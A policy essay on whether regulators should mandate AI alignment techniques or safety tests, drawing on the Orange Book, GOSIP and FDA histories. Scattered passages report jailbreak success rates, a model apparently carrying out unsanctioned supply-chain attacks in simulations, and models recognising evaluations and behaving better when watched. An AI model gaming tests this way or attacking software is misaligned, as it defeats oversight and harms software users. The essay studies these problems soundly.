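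Filters around a model have produced similar results, but those results may not hold up against newer attacks. In January 2025 Anthropic sent 10,000 machine-written attack prompts to an unfiltered model and to one with classifiers that screened requests and answers. The attacks succeeded 86 percent of the time against the unfiltered model and 4.4 percent against the filtered one, which refused only slightly more harmless requests. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks (single attacks that work on many different requests) against the best defended systems. Because the 4.4 percent rate was measured against the attacks of January 2025, a regulator would be unwise to treat it as a lasting property of the filters.

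If developers remove dangerous material from the training data, the model never learns it. In October 2026 AISI assessed this kind of filtering for open-weight protein models, which anyone can download, and found that it removed the unwanted ability without much damage to others. The safeguard did not necessarily survive fine-tuning, though, so someone who downloaded a filtered model could perhaps restore the ability by training it further. Filtering would be a more promising requirement for companies that keep their weights private, since they control any later training. China already requires filtering, but mostly of illegal and politically sensitive content, so AISI's result is little evidence of how well the Chinese rule works.

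Some techniques are meant to find misbehaviour. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one that translates a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works, into ordinary words. One copy of the model writes a description of the numbers, and another copy tries to recover the numbers from the description. The researchers reward the pair when the recovered numbers are close to the originals, which pushes the descriptions to include the information needed to recover them.

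They tried the tool on a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. AI agents with the tool investigated the model more successfully than agents using other methods, and could succeed without seeing its training data. In pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the tool also revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not mention it. The experiment on the misaligned model shows that the tool can find a planted fault, but not how many natural faults it would miss, because nobody has a complete list of those.

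Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, has changed its goal. For years it tried to understand models completely by breaking them into parts that people could interpret. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was going well. Anthropic's products already use monitors based on interpretability tools, but the team does not think they are reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

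*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier. A rule requiring developers to explain their models' internal workings in full might have sounded rigorous in 2023, but it would now bind two of the leading teams to a programme they have left.

Getting the newer tools to work is increasingly urgent because AISI's researchers have found that a model's visible reasoning is becoming a weaker basis for oversight (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

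An alignment method that works on one model may not work on the next. In September 2026 AISI reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, more often than the company's earlier models had. The result does not show why. The newer model may be better at such attacks, or its training may have weakened a restraint that the older models had. Either way, a regulator that had approved OpenAI's methods based on the earlier models would have been wrong to assume that the approval was still sound for the new one.

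Anthropic's August risk report combines several kinds of evidence to conclude that severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Anthropic judges such misalignment "unlikely" based on its experience with earlier models, and separately "unlikely" based on its tests of the current ones. From its analysis of the training processes, it concludes only that they are "somewhat unlikely" to have produced the problem. It also lists as a limitation that a model's abilities or tendencies could change suddenly as models grow. If a developer with full access to the training gets only modest reassurance from it, a regulator would get less from a certificate that the developer had used an approved technique.

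The evidence for alignment techniques is already better than the Defense Department ever had for Ada, and some techniques clearly reduce particular kinds of misbehaviour. But most of the evidence comes from the company that developed the technique, on one generation of models, using tests the company helped choose. A more convincing trial would have independent researchers train copies of the same model with and without the technique, then test them on problems the developer had never seen. The tests would have to resemble ordinary work so closely that the models could not tell the difference. The researchers would repeat the trial on a more capable model a year later and compare the results with serious incidents after release.

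Outside researchers could run the first trial without a law or a company's permission. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models matched the hacking skills of closed frontier models released four to seven months before them, so the trial could use models only slightly behind the best.

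## Does passing a required test show that a system is safe?

If a government thinks alignment techniques are too unsettled to prescribe, it could instead require developers to pass an evaluation by any method they choose. The United States tried this with computer security. It graded commercial products against the security criteria in the Orange Book and told agencies to use those that met class C2, one of the lower grades. Few products were rated, the ratings usually came late, and rated products eventually proved no harder to attack than others.

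### The grades from D to A1

The Orange Book dealt mainly with protecting secrets on shared computers. The Department of Defense (1985) wanted it to tell manufacturers which security features to build, and to give buyers a standard for comparing products and writing contracts. In the C classes, the owner of a file decides who else may read it. From B1 upwards, the system also labels files by secrecy and enforces the labels, so an owner cannot share a top secret file with someone who lacks the clearance.

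The descriptions below come from *The Computer Security Evaluation Frequently Answered Questions*, a guide from the National Computer Security Center (NCSC), the part of the NSA responsible for the ratings. The counts come from Lipner and include repeat evaluations of new versions.

| Class | What a product needed | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing (for products that failed to reach a higher class) | Not counted |
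| C1 | Basic separation of users from one another's data | 1 |
| C2 | Individual logins, a log of security events and isolation of protected resources | 32 |
| B1 | Secrecy labels that the system enforces | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security rules, a carefully structured design and a search for hidden channels that could leak data | 6 |
| B3 | A security core small enough for evaluators to analyse and test | 5 |
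| A1 | The same functions as B3, with mathematical verification of the design | 4 |

Suppose an analyst on a shared computer copies a personnel file. On a C2 system, the analyst has logged in under a personal account, the file's owner has given the analyst access, and the log can record the copying. When the analyst deletes the copy, the system must also prevent the next user of that disk space from reading the deleted data.

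An early draft of the criteria named IBM's security product RACF as an example of C2, but in 1984 evaluators gave it only a C1. Lipner recalls that RACF fell short because it did not clear old data, which IBM's engineers thought would slow the computer too much. Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question*, instead blames IBM's decision to let customers switch off the log to gain speed. Schaefer helped write the criteria and handed IBM the C1 certificate himself, so even insiders could disagree about why a product had missed a grade.

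### How evaluators worked

A vendor first submitted a proposal. If the government had enough use for the product, about five evaluators spent seven to ten days, usually at the vendor's site, deciding whether it was ready for evaluation. They then analysed the design, ran the vendor's tests and wrote some of their own. Senior evaluators reviewed the findings before the product joined a public list. The government charged no fee, but vendors paid for their own documents, staff time and product improvements.

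The criteria left many questions for the evaluators to settle. Evaluators and vendors argued, for example, over whether the channels that programs use to exchange messages needed the same access controls as files. An online forum for such questions collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. Evaluators treated each ruling like a legal precedent, and Schaefer says a ruling could take from weeks to years. The people who wrote the criteria were little help, because they often disagreed about what they had meant.

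Rulings also tended to add requirements, a pattern Schaefer calls "criteria creep". The written rules for C2 required only a short description of the design, but by the mid-1980s evaluators insisted on much more. Vendors hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but did little to guide the programmers. A law that required "adversarial testing" of AI models would leave at least as many questions open, and developers would need quick answers to them.

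### Late ratings and weak enforcement

A new product took roughly three to six years to develop and release, according to *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, a chapter of a 1991 National Academies report on computer security. Evaluation usually came near the end of that period, so a rating often appeared after the vendor had replaced the product. By 1990 the Center was completing about five evaluations a year, and one of its staff told the report's committee that it didn't speed things up.

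The ratings could fall far behind the products. The database company Sybase began work on a secure database in 1985 and released it in February 1990, before the government had finished its criteria for databases. The committee expected the Air Force to use the product for a full year before evaluators published anything about it.

NTISSC's *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection* (1987) set the minimum security for federal agencies and their contractors, and officials promoted it with the slogan "C2 by '92". Evaluators completed only 30 evaluations, across all classes, in the nine years to the end of 1992. They completed another 28 in 1994 and 1995.

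Agencies often ignored the requirement, much as projects had ignored the Ada mandate. Of 30 government requests for bids from 1989 that the committee examined, five had no security requirements. The Air Force dropped a C2 requirement for personal computers because no suitable product met it. One procurement officer refused to let the Air Force ask for B2 because only one product had that rating, which the officer thought made the requirement anticompetitive. Schaefer could not persuade the Center's own director, or most of its office chiefs, to use any product on the list.

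Britain enforced its equivalent requirement, so vendors had to have their products evaluated before selling them to the government. Smith, in *Trends in Government Endorsed Security Product Evaluations*, gives this as one reason vendors came to prefer the European criteria.

Lipner thinks the American policy eventually worked by default, because most vendors put their standard operating systems through a C2 evaluation and a government buyer could hardly avoid a rated one. Features such as individual logins and security logs are now common. Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway, and judges that the programme did more harm than good.

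### Why the Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book

The Center evaluated only American vendors' products, so European countries set up their own schemes, and a company that sold in both markets had to pay for two evaluations. The Orange Book required a fixed set of features whether or not customers needed them. Under the European criteria, a vendor stated which security functions its product had, and evaluators checked those. European schemes also used private laboratories. Smith, who worked for a security company, reports an informal estimate of $2.5 million for a B1 evaluation in the mid-1990s, against about $1 million for a roughly comparable European one.

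The two sides merged their approaches in the Common Criteria, which became an international standard in 1999. The US government kept the content of C2 in NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which replaced the old class in new evaluations. The end of the Orange Book is therefore stronger evidence about duplicated national schemes than about whether C2 was a good standard.

Stronger evidence against the method began to emerge in the late 1990s, when independent researchers started publishing security flaws in commercial products. Lipner concludes that evaluated products "fared no better under attack than any others". Route Fifty's *GAO* (2006) reported that auditors had criticised the body running the American scheme for having no measurements showing that the Common Criteria improved security. The auditors also found that agencies often could not get a certified version of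 the product they needed, or could get only an old one. In 2014 the body running the scheme decided that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost, and limited the scheme to narrow tests of specific features, similar to the laboratory tests for encryption.

Part of the problem was that customers used products in configurations that evaluators had not tested. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) noted that none of the rated computers had been evaluated with its networking software. Connecting one to a network added unexamined code and formally cancelled the rating. The Department of Defense had warned that a rating did not approve a product for any particular use, but the council thought the simple grades still misled inexperienced buyers into believing that a rated product would solve their security problems.

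### A realistic test of AI takes months

Many AI evaluations are much quicker than an Orange Book evaluation, because software can run thousands of test questions in a day. But a quick test may be weak evidence of what people can do with a model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a more realistic test. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, gave them all internet access, and gave a randomly chosen half the leading AI models as well. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

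Participants with AI got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended, and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session. A regulator that required such a trial for every new model would have to either delay each release by months or accept results from an older model. The Orange Book had the same problem, even though the products it covered changed much more slowly.

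Leading models had beaten experts on written tests of laboratory biology, but they gave the novices little measurable help. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. One explanation is that beginners lack the expertise to spot a bad answer and ask a better question.

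The result is weak evidence that the models were safe. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Because so few people finished the tasks, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The data are consistent with AI users succeeding anywhere from a quarter as often as the others to 2.6 times as often. There were also signs of a small benefit. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

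Whether a model passes can therefore depend on how the rule is worded. These models would have passed under a rule that fails a model only if a trial finds a statistically significant benefit to novices, and a company could improve its chances under that rule by running a smaller trial. A better rule would require the company to show that its model does not raise novices' success rate by more than a set amount. If the limit were a doubling, this trial would not have been enough, because it could not rule out a 2.6-fold increase.

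### Equal scores, unequal work

Benchmarks could also hide large differences between models. Suppose two models each correctly answer 80 percent of the short programming questions in a public set. A company then gives both models ten long projects and grades the results by hand. One model's work is good enough on eight projects and the other's on only three, because the second model rarely checks its own work, which the short questions did not test.

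An invented case cannot show how often this happens. But the novices' results in the biology trial are a good reason for a regulator not to assume that models' scores on questions about hacking or biology rank them by the harm they could do.

Customers also change what they buy, as they did when they connected rated computers to networks. A developer may test a model in a chat window, and a customer may then give it access to email, company files and other AI agents. A certificate for the model alone would not cover that setup, and no regulator could test every combination.

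### Models that recognise a test

An operating system ran the same way in an evaluator's laboratory as in a customer's office, but AI models sometimes notice that they are being tested and may then behave differently. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from evaluations and which came from real use. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the evaluation as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 92 percent for the human comparison group.

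The second International AI Safety Report said that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, as Anthropic's researchers found when they translated the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.6 into words. The models that OpenAI and Apollo Research tested for covert behaviour acted better when they believed someone was evaluating them, though recognising a test does not prove that a model will exploit it.

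If a model behaves well in all 1,000 test cases, a tester can be about 95 percent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 0.3 percent of similar cases. But if the model recognised 900 of the cases as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 100 are evidence of its ordinary behaviour. With 100 cases, the tester can be 95 percent confident only that the model misbehaves less than about 3 percent of the time. The tester may not know which cases the model recognised.

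In 2015 US officials revealed that Volkswagen had installed software that detected emissions tests and fully controlled the cars' pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, and investigators could look for the code. An AI model could learn in training to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it, and investigators would have no such code to find.

### Training to the test

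When a test is public and fixed, companies can prepare for it. Some preparation is harmless or even the purpose of the test. If a vendor added a security log only to earn a C2 rating, its customers still got the log. But benchmark questions only sample the behaviour that a regulator cares about. A developer that trains its model on 1,000 published questions may improve its answers to those questions without improving much on anything else.

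A developer can also inflate its score without training on the questions. Suppose the pass mark is 90 percent on 1,000 questions, and a developer has 20 versions of a model that would each answer 89 percent of questions of this kind acceptably. Each version has about a 17 percent chance of passing by luck. If the versions' errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 97 percent. The developer can then release a certified version that is no safer than the other 19. A rule could reduce this problem by requiring developers to report every attempt or to choose one version before testing.

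### Secret tests, independent testers and rules on effort

The usual remedy for training to the test is to keep the questions secret and replace them often. Evaluators under the Orange Book did a little of this by adding their own tests to the vendor's. Keeping questions secret is harder with AI, because a tester usually has to send them to the developer's computers, where the developer could record them. A regulator could instead run the model on its own machines, if the developer handed over the weights and the regulator could protect them.

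Keeping the questions secret also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them, and a company that fails will want to know why. The regulator could publish each set of questions after retiring it. But a new set may be easier or harder than the last, so a change in scores could come from the questions rather than the models. Reusing some old questions would allow a fair comparison, though those are the most likely to have leaked. A model may also still recognise a secret test as a test.

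Independent evaluators would stop companies from assessing their own systems, as they largely do under China's standard. The Orange Book evaluators were independent, working for the government or for research organisations under contract to it. But many were recent graduates, and Schaefer received complaints that they knew less than the developers they were assessing. A new AI regulator could have the same problem, since many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that make them.

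Private laboratories can do more evaluations, but they depend on the companies that hire them. Smith found that vendors sought out the cheapest criteria and laboratories. In late 1999, American laboratories' first estimates for Common Criteria work were two to three times as high as British ones. A low price does not prove that a laboratory is lenient, but a lenient one would easily find customers. Illinois forbids AI developers to tie auditors' pay to their findings, but developers still hire the auditors. A regulator could go further by assigning laboratories to developers and paying the laboratories from a levy on the industry.

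A third proposal would specify how hard testers must try to bring out a model's abilities. Without such a rule, a company could make its model look harmless by testing it badly. Hong and colleagues turned off the models' safety filters and gave every participant four hours of training, but 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to analyse. Heavier users did no better at growing cells, so requiring more use might not have helped. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

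A rule on testing effort might require testers to remove safeguards, give the model suitable tools, train it further on the task and spend a minimum amount on computing. Companies would have little reason to exceed the minimum, while a criminal could spend more. Requiring results at several levels of spending would be more informative. Suppose a model succeeds at 10 percent of hacking tasks with $100 of computing, 25 percent with $1,000 and 40 percent with $10,000. Its success rate is still rising, so the tester has not found its limit. If the rate were only 26 percent with $10,000, the regulator could be more confident that the tests had come close to the limit, at least until someone invented a better way to use the model.

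### How to find out whether a test predicts harm

None of these safeguards shows that a model with a better score will do less damage. The National Research Council suggested a way to find out whether better-rated products were safer in computer security. An independent team would review a product's design before release, and evaluators would then study installed systems and track security incidents. This would have been cheaper and faster than the Center's process. The committee accepted that the first customers would get less protection. That is reasonable for ordinary software flaws, but not for a model that could help cause a catastrophe or one with public weights, which its developer cannot recall.

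For more common harms, such as leaks of private data, a regulator could compare test results with incidents across many models. The table gives invented figures for four models.

| Model | Leaks in 1,000 test tasks | Leaks per million real tasks if the test is useful | Leaks per million real tasks if it is useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 15 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 16 | 17 |
| D | 9 | 25 | 5 |

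The test should rank the models roughly by how many leaks they will have, and do so more accurately than a guess based on their age or their developer's record. It does not have to predict the exact number, which will depend on how many people attack each model. Four models would be too few to tell whether an accurate ranking was luck, so the regulator would need results from perhaps twenty or more. The regulator would also have to account for differences in use, since a model used by banks will attract more thieves than one used to write poems.

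Three features of the study would need to be in the rule from the start:

- Developers would report how many tasks their models performed as well as how many went wrong, because a count of incidents means little without the total.
- Independent investigators would check a random sample of real use, with protections for privacy. Otherwise a company could appear safe by looking for fewer problems.
- Testers would record full scores and publish their predictions before release. Models that fail may never reach the public, so a study that recorded only "pass" would have nothing to compare.

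The study would also need the test to stay fairly stable for several years, which conflicts with replacing the questions often. A regulator could keep one secret set unchanged for research and use newer sets to decide which models pass.

A regulator cannot validate a test for catastrophic harm by waiting for catastrophes, so it would have to check the test against something closer to the harm, such as repeated versions of the trial by Hong and colleagues with enough participants to rule out a doubling of the success rate. If models with higher scores on a written biology test consistently helped novices more in the laboratory, the regulator could use the written test between trials. If they did not, it should stop treating a low score as evidence of safety.

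## Does a government buyer's failure predict a regulator's?

The failed mandates mostly governed what software agencies and their contractors bought or how they wrote it. The Department of Defense could refuse a program written in C, but it could not stop a bank from buying one. AI laws apply to developers whoever their customers are, so a regulator can close many of the gaps that let people avoid the old mandates. But that power would not help it choose a good technique, and would make a bad choice more harmful.

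The clearest case of people going around a mandate is GOSIP, the federal standard for computer networks.

### How OSI became the official choice

Computers need shared rules, called protocols, to exchange data. In the 1980s each manufacturer had its own, so an agency's machines often could not communicate with one another. Two sets of protocols offered a solution. Researchers funded by the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) had developed TCP/IP, which the internet still uses. Committees of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began work on the other set, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), in 1977.

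*The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) describes how computer makers, telephone companies and governments negotiated OSI. They divided communication into seven layers, from physical cables up to applications such as email, so that separate committees could work on each. Every standard had to pass four stages of approval. When computer scientists and telephone engineers disagreed about the basic way to send data, the committees included both methods, which made OSI larger and more complicated.

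OSI still looked like the safe choice. In 1985 the National Research Council recommended that the Defense Department move from TCP/IP to OSI, which IBM and many European governments also supported. According to History of Computer Communications' *The NBS in Action*, a senior defence official wrote in 1987 that OSI would become the department's only mandatory protocols two years after the federal standard was approved.

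In September 1986 NIST brought agencies together to write that standard. OSI had so many options that two compliant products could still fail to work together, so the group chose a subset, the Government OSI Profile, or GOSIP. NIST published it in August 1988, the government adopted it in February 1989, and agencies had to specify it in contracts from 15 August 1990. *GOSIP overview* described this as the retirement of TCP/IP.

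Officials expected the mandate to encourage companies to develop OSI products, which would lower prices and let agencies connect machines from different makers. *GOSIP overview* told vendors they would need such products to get a share of the $22.5 billion the government expected to spend in fiscal 1992. Russell puts the 1988 US market for computer communications at $4.9 billion, so the larger figure must have covered much more than networks.

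### A rule about buying, not using

NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991) applied when agencies acquired network products that did the same job as the OSI protocols. Agencies could keep their existing networks and, "for the indefinite future", could also buy other products, including ones that used a manufacturer's private protocols. An agency could therefore buy OSI software, leave it unused and run its network on TCP/IP.

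Purvy (2022), in *GOSIP & compliance*, quotes a history of the period which says that many network administrators resisted GOSIP, the US government's mandate to buy OSI networking products, and kept using TCP/IP, noting that the mandate covered only procurement. In 1994 Tech Monitor reported observers as saying that most OSI technology bought under government requirements had never been unwrapped, though nobody seems to have counted.

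Even organizations that promoted OSI used its rival, TCP/IP. The Corporation for Open Systems, a non-profit set up to test OSI products, chose TCP/IP for its own network in 1987 because its computer supplier did not yet support OSI. Crocker (2022), who had managed engineers working on both kinds of software, recalled in the discussion Purvy started that ISO's own computing department bought TCP/IP from his company. He also recalled that when the company asked customers whether they wanted tools for moving between the two, they wanted tools for moving from OSI to TCP/IP. Another participant, Andy (2022), was sure that a required transition plan had gone unused. These are memories from three decades later, but they fit what NIST was publishing at the time.

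In about 1991, *GOSIP overview* reported that only a few certified OSI products existed and that they were immature. The first version of the standard covered email and file transfer but not logging in to a remote computer, which TCP/IP users could already do. Agencies did not have to specify that function until October 1992. In June of that year, nearly two years after enforcement began, NIST's *TCP/IP or OSI?* (1992) stated that complete open solutions were not yet available.

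The government had allowed TCP/IP from the start. In August 1990, the month enforcement began, Cerf, one of TCP/IP's designers, and Mills, who worked for NIST, set out the official view of the board that oversaw the internet's development in *Explaining the Role of GOSIP* (Cerf and Mills, 1990). Cerf (2022) recalled that they wrote the memo so that people could use TCP/IP indefinitely while OSI products matured.

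As TCP/IP kept spreading, the government set up a panel of nine agency staff members to review the policy (Bradner, *Not Just GOSIP Anymore*, 1994). The panel concluded that no single set of protocols met every government need. It advised choosing protocols by cost, existing equipment, the products on the market and the need to connect with others (NIST, *Availability of Report of the Federal Internetworking Requirements Panel*, 1994). NIST ended the OSI requirement in May 1995. Its *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) kept OSI as an option and added the internet's standards, without mandating TCP/IP.

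### How a small buyer loses

Some invented figures illustrate why the government's purchases did not determine what the rest of the market bought. Suppose customers buy 100,000 copies of networking software a year, including 10,000 bought by the government, and each type of software costs $5 million a year to develop and support.

1. The government requires OSI, and everyone else buys TCP/IP. Makers must charge $500 a copy to cover the cost of the OSI software, but only about $56 for TCP/IP.
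2. A TCP/IP user can exchange data with nine times as many of the new machines, and with all the older ones that already use it.
3. An agency that works with universities and contractors needs TCP/IP to reach them. It buys both products and uses one.
4. The OSI makers hear from few users, so they find fewer faults. They move their engineers to the product that sells, and OSI falls further behind.
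5. Officials find it easier to justify exceptions. Government purchases of OSI fall to 5,000 copies, and the cost of each rises to $1,000.

The result depends on the government's share of purchases. If it bought 60,000 of the 100,000 copies, OSI would cost about $83 a copy and TCP/IP $125, and most machines would use OSI. Other customers would then have good reasons to switch.

*GOSIP overview* called the government the largest single purchaser of network components, but the largest buyer can still have a small share of the market. Choi says the government is just one customer for commercial software and cannot move that market alone. Ada had the same problem, with about 2 percent of US applications. In Nextgov's *A matter of standards*, a former leader of a federation of government computing councils recalled that the government "had a big say in things" in the early days of automation,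 before commercial buyers became more influential.

TCP/IP owed its lead partly to support from some parts of the government, even as another part was requiring OSI. In the early 1980s ARPA and another defence agency paid researchers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems, including Berkeley's version of Unix. The Internet Hall of Fame (2015), which is not a neutral source on the outcome, says that two government agencies supported the internet steadily throughout the decade.

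### When the government controlled the network

An earlier switch had worked. On 1 January 1983, ARPA stopped supporting the old protocol on its research network, the ARPANET. Its contractors had to adopt TCP/IP or lose their connection. Buying TCP/IP without using it did not satisfy the rule.

ARPA's switch to TCP/IP is a better model for an AI regulator than GOSIP is. ARPA dealt with a fairly small group of organisations and had paid for working software before the deadline. A regulator of frontier models would also have few organisations to watch, whereas GOSIP depended on purchasing staff across the whole government. But ARPA knew that TCP/IP worked, and it could see who had switched because it ran the network. A regulator could not tell so easily whether an alignment technique had worked.

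Regulators also have stronger penalties. According to Choi, a government buyer can cancel the contract, exclude the supplier from future work or, in extreme cases, prosecute it for making false claims. A company with few government customers has little to fear from the first two. The European Commission, by contrast, can fine a developer a share of its worldwide turnover and order a model off the market.

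A regulator's rule also applies to every seller. In the invented example, a law requiring OSI in all networking software would have made it illegal to sell the $56 alternative. That would have eliminated the price gap and the reason for buying two products.

But such a law would have badly damaged networking. OSI software was immature in 1990, and banning everything else might have held back the internet for years. The administrators who kept using TCP/IP protected their agencies from a bad official choice, and their behaviour eventually persuaded the government to change its mind. If a regulator prescribed the wrong alignment technique and companies obeyed, their behaviour would not reveal the mistake. The regulator would have to look for mistakes itself, perhaps by letting some developers test alternatives under supervision and by making the rule expire unless new evidence supported it.

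### A regulator with the power to refuse

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a useful comparison because it had the power that NIST lacked. According to Choi, manufacturers cannot distribute medical device software until the FDA clears it. Regulating this software also looks easier than regulating all software, because it is only one kind of product and people generally agree that a faulty heart monitor is dangerous.

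The FDA published a draft software policy in 1987, never made it final, and withdrew it in 2005 without explanation. In 2011 it said it would be "impractical to prepare an overarching software policy" for all medical devices. Choi concludes that the FDA ran into the same difficulty as NIST. In his view, a central agency's advantage over a court is that it can gather expert knowledge and turn it into uniform rules. If the experts have not agreed, the agency has little to gather, however much power it has.

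Approval before sale also fits badly with products that change often. A manufacturer has to ask whether each software update could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and may have to apply again if it could. Devices that use AI can change even more often. The FDA has responded by letting a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes. For example, a company that sells software for finding tumours on scans could propose to retrain it every three months and release the new version only if it finds at least as many tumours in a fixed set of test scans, with no more false alarms. Once the FDA accepted the plan, the company could make those updates without applying again each time.

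Choi sees these plans as another retreat from central standards towards management by each company. They do move away from general rules, but the tumour example includes a firm requirement that the regulator approved in advance. A frontier developer could make a similar promise about its model's updates, but it would have difficulty finding a test set as trustworthy as scans whose diagnoses doctors have already confirmed.

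The FDA's 1987 policy was never binding, so its withdrawal was not the failure of a mandate. The FDA did not explain why it gave up, and it may have been able to write a rule but preferred flexibility. It could still refuse individual devices throughout those years. This history is good evidence that legal power is not enough to produce a general rule for software, but much weaker evidence that a regulator cannot control dangerous products. It supports reviewing each company's evidence rather than prescribing one technique for all of them.

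### Customers who choose a model from elsewhere

Customers can get around an AI law even if it binds every developer within a government's reach. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. If its developer is abroad, a regulator may struggle to enforce a fine. Even if the developer withdraws the model, people still have the copies they downloaded.

Customers may prefer an open-weight model because it is cheaper or easier to customise than a closed one. Federal administrators had similar reasons for preferring TCP/IP.

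A government ban on foreign open-weight models in its contract work would be another buyer's rule. A contractor might drop the models from all its work to avoid running two systems, but a company that sells nothing to the government could ignore the rule.

The substitutes can also be close in quality. The two leading open-weight models that AISI tested in 2026 were four to seven months behind closed models in hacking skills. Suppose the gap is four months for other work too.

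That gap limits how long a rule could delay closed models before customers had a reason to leave. If a required test delayed each closed model by one month, the best one would still be about three months ahead. With a four-month delay, customers could download an equally good model. If the test took as long as the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, which ran nearly eight months from its first session to publication, closed models would be about four months behind. The calculation assumes that the gap stays the same and that only closed models have to wait. It also relies on hacking skills being a fair guide to general usefulness, which they may not be.

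Customers would have an alternative if a rule made domestic models slower to arrive, more expensive or less helpful. Rules that customers never notice, such as requiring developers to encrypt stored weights or report incidents to the government, are unlikely to drive them away.

A government could close the gap by regulating customers too, for example by requiring hospitals and banks to use only models that meet its standard. This would control use, as the ARPANET switch did. But the regulator would then have to inspect thousands of organisations instead of a handful of developers, losing one of its main advantages over the agencies that enforced GOSIP.

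### How voluntary advice becomes hard to refuse

A government can also pressure companies without giving a regulator new powers. It can publish a voluntary framework, and lawmakers can later attach legal benefits to following it. Ohio did this in 2018 with a safe harbour, which protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions.

Ohio's Data Protection Act gives a business a defence against lawsuits over data breaches if it creates, maintains and complies with a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. The law lists six frameworks, and the first three come from NIST. No business has to adopt one, but a business that doesn't can't use this defence.

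Suppose a company has a 2 percent chance each year of a breach lawsuit that would cost it $5 million, for an expected cost of $100,000 a year. If the framework gives it a defence that would defeat half of such lawsuits, the defence is worth $50,000 a year, so the company should adopt the framework if doing so costs $30,000. Its insurer can make the same calculation and may charge more to companies that have not adopted the framework.

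The pressure can spread to places without such a law. A court in a negligence case decides whether a company took reasonable care, and common practice in the industry is one kind of evidence. The more companies follow the framework, the harder it is for the others to justify not following it. Choi cites some legal scholars who already see state laws converging on a combination that includes NIST's cybersecurity framework.

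An agency could satisfy GOSIP with software it never installed. The Ohio law closes that loophole, at least on paper, because a business has to comply with its own programme. Choi objects that the programme may contain very little. NIST's framework lets companies place themselves in numbered tiers, and two companies in the same tier may have nothing measurable in common. He also finds no clear evidence that companies that ignore the framework suffer worse outcomes, so he doubts that courts should treat ignoring it as careless.

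The same could happen with NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. If a legislature gave developers a defence for following it, their lawyers would probably insist that they adopt it. If a later version recommended a particular alignment technique, developers would have to use the technique or lose the defence. That would be close to a mandate, but without a waiver procedure or a regulator responsible for revising it. Officials who write voluntary guidance should therefore consider how it would work if a court enforced it.

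Leaving the standard entirely to case-by-case enforcement has a different drawback. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, brings cases against companies with unreasonable software practices. Critics complain that it does not publish clear rules in advance, so a company may learn the standard only when the commission accuses it of falling short.

Derek Bambauer and Melanie Teplinsky, two legal scholars whom Choi cites, suggest making developers automatically liable if they use any of a list of defined bad practices. This reverses the safe harbour, which protects companies that follow good practices. For AI, the list might include releasing a frontier model without testing it for dangerous capabilities, or storing its weights unencrypted. Experts might agree on such a list much sooner than on the best alignment technique. A court could also check whether a developer had run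 any tests more easily than whether its tests were good enough.
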